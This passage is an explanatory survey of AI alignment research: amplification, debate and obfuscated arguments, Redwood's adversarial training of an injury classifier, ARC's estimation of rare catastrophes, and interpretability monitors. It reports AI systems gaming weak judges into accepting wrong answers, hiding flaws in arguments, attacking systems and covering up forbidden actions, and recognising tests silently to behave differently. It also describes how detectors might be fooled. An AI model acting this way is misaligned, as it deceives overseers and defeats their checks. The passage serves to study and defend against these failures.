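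The splitting itself caused some mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but the evidence for that meaning was scattered through the review and didn't fit into a short quotation.

OpenAI tried a larger task the following year. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut novels into sections, had a version of the language model GPT-3 summarise each section, and then had it summarise the summaries until one covered the whole book. People could give feedback at each level without reading the book, because they could judge a summary of several chapters against the summaries it was based on. Collecting feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

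Wu and colleagues paid people to read 40 popular new books and rate summaries of them. A little over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as some human-written summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse. They often read like lists of events. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which was given only that passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A theme built from many small details can also disappear, because no single detail seems important enough to include in a chapter summary.

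The results also cast doubt on how well the method works over many levels. Errors accumulated from the lower levels to the higher ones, and training on the whole tree of tasks worked no better than training on one small part near the bottom. Christiano helped manage the project. Its task was closer to real work than the permutation puzzles, but the rule for dividing the text was fixed, so the project didn't test whether people or models can find a good way to divide an unfamiliar problem. It is also an example of recursive reward modelling, a related proposal in which people use models they have already trained to help evaluate the next one.

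### Debate and arguments that hide their flaws

In amplification, an overseer must combine the answers to many subquestions. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a different approach in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who wins. Each debater has a reason to point out the weakest part of the other's case, so the judge may need to examine only one small part of a very large argument. In an idealised version where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little time can reach correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of computer memory but may take extremely long to solve.

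The assumption turned out to matter when people tried debating physics questions. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant, which made it hard for the opponent to change the meaning later. They could not fix the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument out of plausible subclaims without checking which are true. Both debaters may know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

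Barnes and Christiano's simplified example uses a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and concludes that it has no prime factors. One of the first two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't always tell which, because that would let them factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that quickly. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about an entirely correct long argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano considered this a possible limit on amplification as well as debate, because both may be trustworthy only when an argument is small, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

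*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a partial solution, in which the second debater estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. It works for arguments that small errors can't overturn, though its guarantee covers only average performance over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to each individual question. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because two-thirds of the published papers on it support it, and that a majority would be enough. If a majority doesn't support it, she must have misrepresented at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those she cited and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If Alice instead cites 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so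 Bob can object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses.

Debate needs far fewer checks than a complete review when arguments have several levels. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, a complete review covers about 970,000 claims at the lowest level. If Bob has a one in four chance of finding the flaw at each level, he catches a lie in one debate out of 64, and about 300 repetitions give him a 99 percent chance of catching it. Li and colleagues also proved that no debate method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Such methods therefore don't cover long arguments in which every step has to be right, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check.

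Recent experiments suggest that debate can still help in practice. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to convince it that wrong answers were correct, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers.

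The gain depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. But a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

The judge also has to make good use of the critic. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Researchers can verify answers in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, so neither study shows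 that debate would improve a city plan.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants were selected so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while talking to a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, did not improve it. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

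Combining several people's judgments of the same debate in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain, even when Carro and colleagues added more judges, as one would expect if the models share their errors. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident.

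## Can AI systems be kept from catastrophic failure on inputs nobody has tested?

Better judges help only with behaviour they are shown. As DeepMind (2019) pointed out, developers usually train a system on one set of examples and test it on another, which measures its average performance. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A test of 100,000 random inputs has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, but a company that uses the system to answer 100 million requests a day should expect about 100 failures daily. The test is even weaker evidence about inputs unlike any of those in it.

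Besides adversarial training, Christiano's 2017 essay lists two approaches to reliability. Developers could train many models and act only when the models agree, hoping that at least one has learned the right rule. This doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake, and a system that stops whenever they disagree may be little use in unfamiliar situations. Developers could also try to learn "the right model", whose structure matches the process behind the data so closely that it should work on new inputs.

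In February 2018 Christiano replaced this list with adversarial training, verification and transparency. He dropped agreement among models because he had become too pessimistic about it, and he considered learning the right model a long shot. He also wrote that the difficulty of making systems perform well in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with known methods might be impossible.

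### Ruling out only malign failures

Christiano's optimism depended on trying to prevent only malign failures, as his security standard does. Ordinary mistakes, which he called benign failures, can still do great harm when the stakes are high, or give an attacker something to exploit. But he thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case.

The two kinds of failure can overlap. If a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies that prediction, even a small error in the prediction gives it a goal that conflicts with the person's. Christiano hoped the distinction would be sharper in systems that aim to remain correctable by their operators rather than to find the best possible outcome, but he called this hope highly speculative.

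Adversarial training can miss malign failures no matter how long testers search. If finding the Nth failure takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds, testers need 17 minutes to find the tenth, more than a year to find the 25th and 34 years to find the 30th. A thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more failures. Christiano expected the world to be so much more complex than any training procedure that it would inevitably produce failures the testers had missed.

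He suggested several ways to make the search easier. Testers could look inside the model for signs of where it might fail. They could count a test as successful if it triggered reasoning in the model that might lead to catastrophe under other conditions. They could also control part of the model's internal activity directly, although with too much control they could make any model misbehave.

Verification means proving that no input causes bad behaviour. The simplest proof would check every possible input, but there are far too many. Shorter proofs are extremely hard to find for a model that does anything interesting. It is also unclear what to prove, because nobody can define catastrophic behaviour precisely. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. A commenter objected that most verification methods need fast, unlimited access to the definition,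 and consulting this one would take a lot of computation. Christiano replied that verification might not add much overhead if the property was easy to satisfy and the behaviour developers wanted was hard to learn.

Transparency means understanding what happens inside a model. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and test only their behaviour. After a few generations, the humans solve every problem, so the aliens conclude that the humans always will. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

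Focusing on malign failures helps most with untested inputs. A malign failure requires intelligence, and training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. The parts that could cause a malign failure should therefore already be active on ordinary training data, where researchers can study them. But if developers keep training away the failures they understand, the remaining failures may be ones they don't understand. Christiano advised developers who were at all unsure of their methods to treat any possible catastrophe they discovered as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

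### The injury experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. One language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those in which a character seemed to get hurt. Any injury the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

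Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that Christiano divides alignment into two main difficulties: judging a system's actions and avoiding catastrophes. The experiment isolated the difficulty of avoiding catastrophes, since people can easily recognise an injury in a story.

The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled passages. It then went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

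1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to write an injury that the original classifier missed and 26 minutes to write one that the final version missed. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The failures also became milder. In the worst of ten passages that the original classifier missed, a character has lost a hand, while the worst of ten that the final one missed only implies a death, when a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling.

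An ordinary test did not reveal this improvement. Of about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of those. Both used strict settings that rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, which did little harm because the program could propose another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues left open whether such strict settings would also work for text generation in general. When they used the tool to attack the models, they found more serious failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries. Doubling the time attackers needed to find a failure was real progress, but a more inventive attacker could still find one.

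### ARC's plan to estimate rare catastrophes

ARC first worked on the difficulty of judging actions. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a model to report what it knows, a problem they called "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a model knows that someone has tampered with a security camera, but the people watching the footage do not. Developers can train the model to answer questions about the scene, but they can reward only answers that seem right to them. A model that reports what the viewers would believe therefore gets the same reward as one that reports what it knows whenever the viewers are right. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still classes eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise, unlike failures such as flattery, which AI agents can now reduce using public benchmarks.

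In November 2025 ARC described how its work might fit into a complete alignment method. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, start with an AI system M and a catastrophe detector C, which could consist of several AI systems that investigate M's output together. C gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. If inputs x come from a distribution D, the probability of catastrophe is

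P = E<sub>x∼D</sub>[C(M(x))],

the average of the detector's verdicts. Adversarial training then changes D to make P as large as possible, while it changes M to make P as small as possible.

Neyman and colleagues see two main obstacles. First, if M is smarter than C, it may find catastrophic outputs that C accepts. Eliciting M's latent knowledge would help, because developers could ask M what it had done. Second, even with a perfect detector, developers need to know P, and they can't find it by running M on random inputs if catastrophes are very rare.

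ARC's work since 2025 has concentrated on the second obstacle. In its example, C reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about a million samples each. Without that knowledge, they would need about 10<sup>18</sup> samples, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million per second.

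This shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. A model that was waiting for an opportunity to do harm might well make them occur together, so an estimator can't assume independence.

Real networks contain much more complicated structure, which Neyman and colleagues don't expect people to understand. They want an explanation in a formal language that an algorithm could use to calculate P, even if the explanation is as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. They call this "full, algorithmic understanding", as opposed to the partial, human understanding that most other research on the inside of networks aims for.

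ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Informally, it says that for any computation that starts from a random input, a "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but the usual rule, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The three-million-sample estimate breaks this rule because it still uses samples to estimate the probability of each condition. A fully mechanistic estimate would derive those probabilities from the network too.

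The principle is limited to matching sampling because it has to cover every case. Neyman and colleagues expect their methods to do much better on the trained networks people use.

### Results for networks that have learned nothing

Some averages are easy to calculate without samples. Suppose a neuron receives a number z from a standard bell curve and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a network, the neurons' outputs become inputs to the next layer, so an estimator also has to account for how those outputs vary together.

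ARC's researchers did this for networks with random weights. Their method calculates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, dropping terms that contribute too little to justify the computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the computation this takes with that of sampling. With n neurons in each layer, one run of the network takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and sampling needs 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs to reach an error of about ε. Sampling therefore takes about n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> steps, while ARC's best method takes about n/ε<sup>2</sup>. ARC's method is guaranteed to need less computation only if the network is wide enough, and the computation it needs grows faster with the number of layers than sampling's does. But in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with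 less than a hundredth of the computation.

ARC's method did even better on rare events. A hundred thousand samples give almost no information about an event with a probability of one in ten million. With a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities that low to within 30 percent.

Eight days later, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other random problems. In one, the task is to estimate how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and rules out one assignment in eight, so two conditions with no variables in common leave 49 out of 64. But two conditions that share variables, such as "a, b or c is true" and "a or b is true, or c is false", can leave only 48, because no assignment breaks both. The method adds one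 condition at a time and then simplifies the result, keeping the information most likely to matter for the final average. Without the simplification, the calculation would grow exponentially.

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it can't have learned to deceive anyone. Hilton compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. ARC's researchers did train one small network to imitate another by using only their estimates, although this worked no better than ordinary training. Such training might eventually teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training samples.

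In June 2026 Michael Winer, an ARC researcher speaking for himself, set out the steps he hopes will lead to an aligned system. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, use that structure to better estimate how often the model causes a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC still needs estimators for many more kinds of network and tools that find the structure a network has learned. It needs to handle real inputs, such as people's messages to ChatGPT, which nobody can describe with a simple formula. It also needs a mathematically well-defined score for outputs, which could be far too slow for practical use. An optional tool would check whether outputs look good for the right reasons, which is relevant to the problem of fooling the detector.

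### A counterexample from an AI system

ARC also tried to make its central principle more precise. The squared error of random sampling with n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors grows without limit as n increases. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, so that its squared errors added up to a finite total. Unlike "mechanistic", that property has an exact definition, so researchers could have asked AI systems to search for estimators that have it.

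*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model, in work with ARC, found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture, which counts how often an estimator accesses its input. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. It also means that the main version, which counts computation, is very likely false. ARC had worked on the problem for about six months and was about to release its paper when the model found the counterexample.

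Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling. They checked that the counterexample doesn't also refute this principle. They had already found estimators with the stronger property for several problems, and those results still hold. The stronger property had another weakness as a proxy, since some methods that spread their samples evenly have it without being mechanistic.

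This is a bigger setback for formalizing the principle. Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove or refute it, and ARC can only gather evidence from particular cases.

The conjecture took about a person-year of work. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they started. They write that they should have expected AI systems to soon have a good chance of solving such a well-defined problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

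David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, had raised broader objections in three posts in 2025. He argued that it is difficult to find explanations of networks, to use them to detect when a model behaves normally for abnormal reasons, and to estimate low probabilities. ARC recommended the posts to readers interested in objections to its plans (Hilton 2025, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*). Winer responds that Matolcsi wrote before much of what ARC now considers central. That is a fair reply on low probabilities, where ARC has since produced results, though only for random networks. It is a weaker reply on finding explanations, because Winer still lists tools for finding learned structure as missing.

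### Interpretability turns to nearer problems

ARC still wants complete explanations, but other groups have moved away from them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading it. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

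One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not state this in its output. This makes ordinary tests less informative, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

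Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can catch a dangerous plan while the model is forming it, even on an input nobody foresaw, but developers can't use it to work out before release how often such plans will occur, which is what ARC wants to calculate.

Some researchers still hope to explain networks in detail. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, thinks researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. He studied an image network whose last layer had almost no understandable neurons, and found that ordinary design improvements made at least 99 percent of that layer's neurons easy to understand. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of adjustable values. That would make human inspection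 much easier, but ARC would still need to know how the neurons work together. As Winer points out, no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would not find deception in any model.
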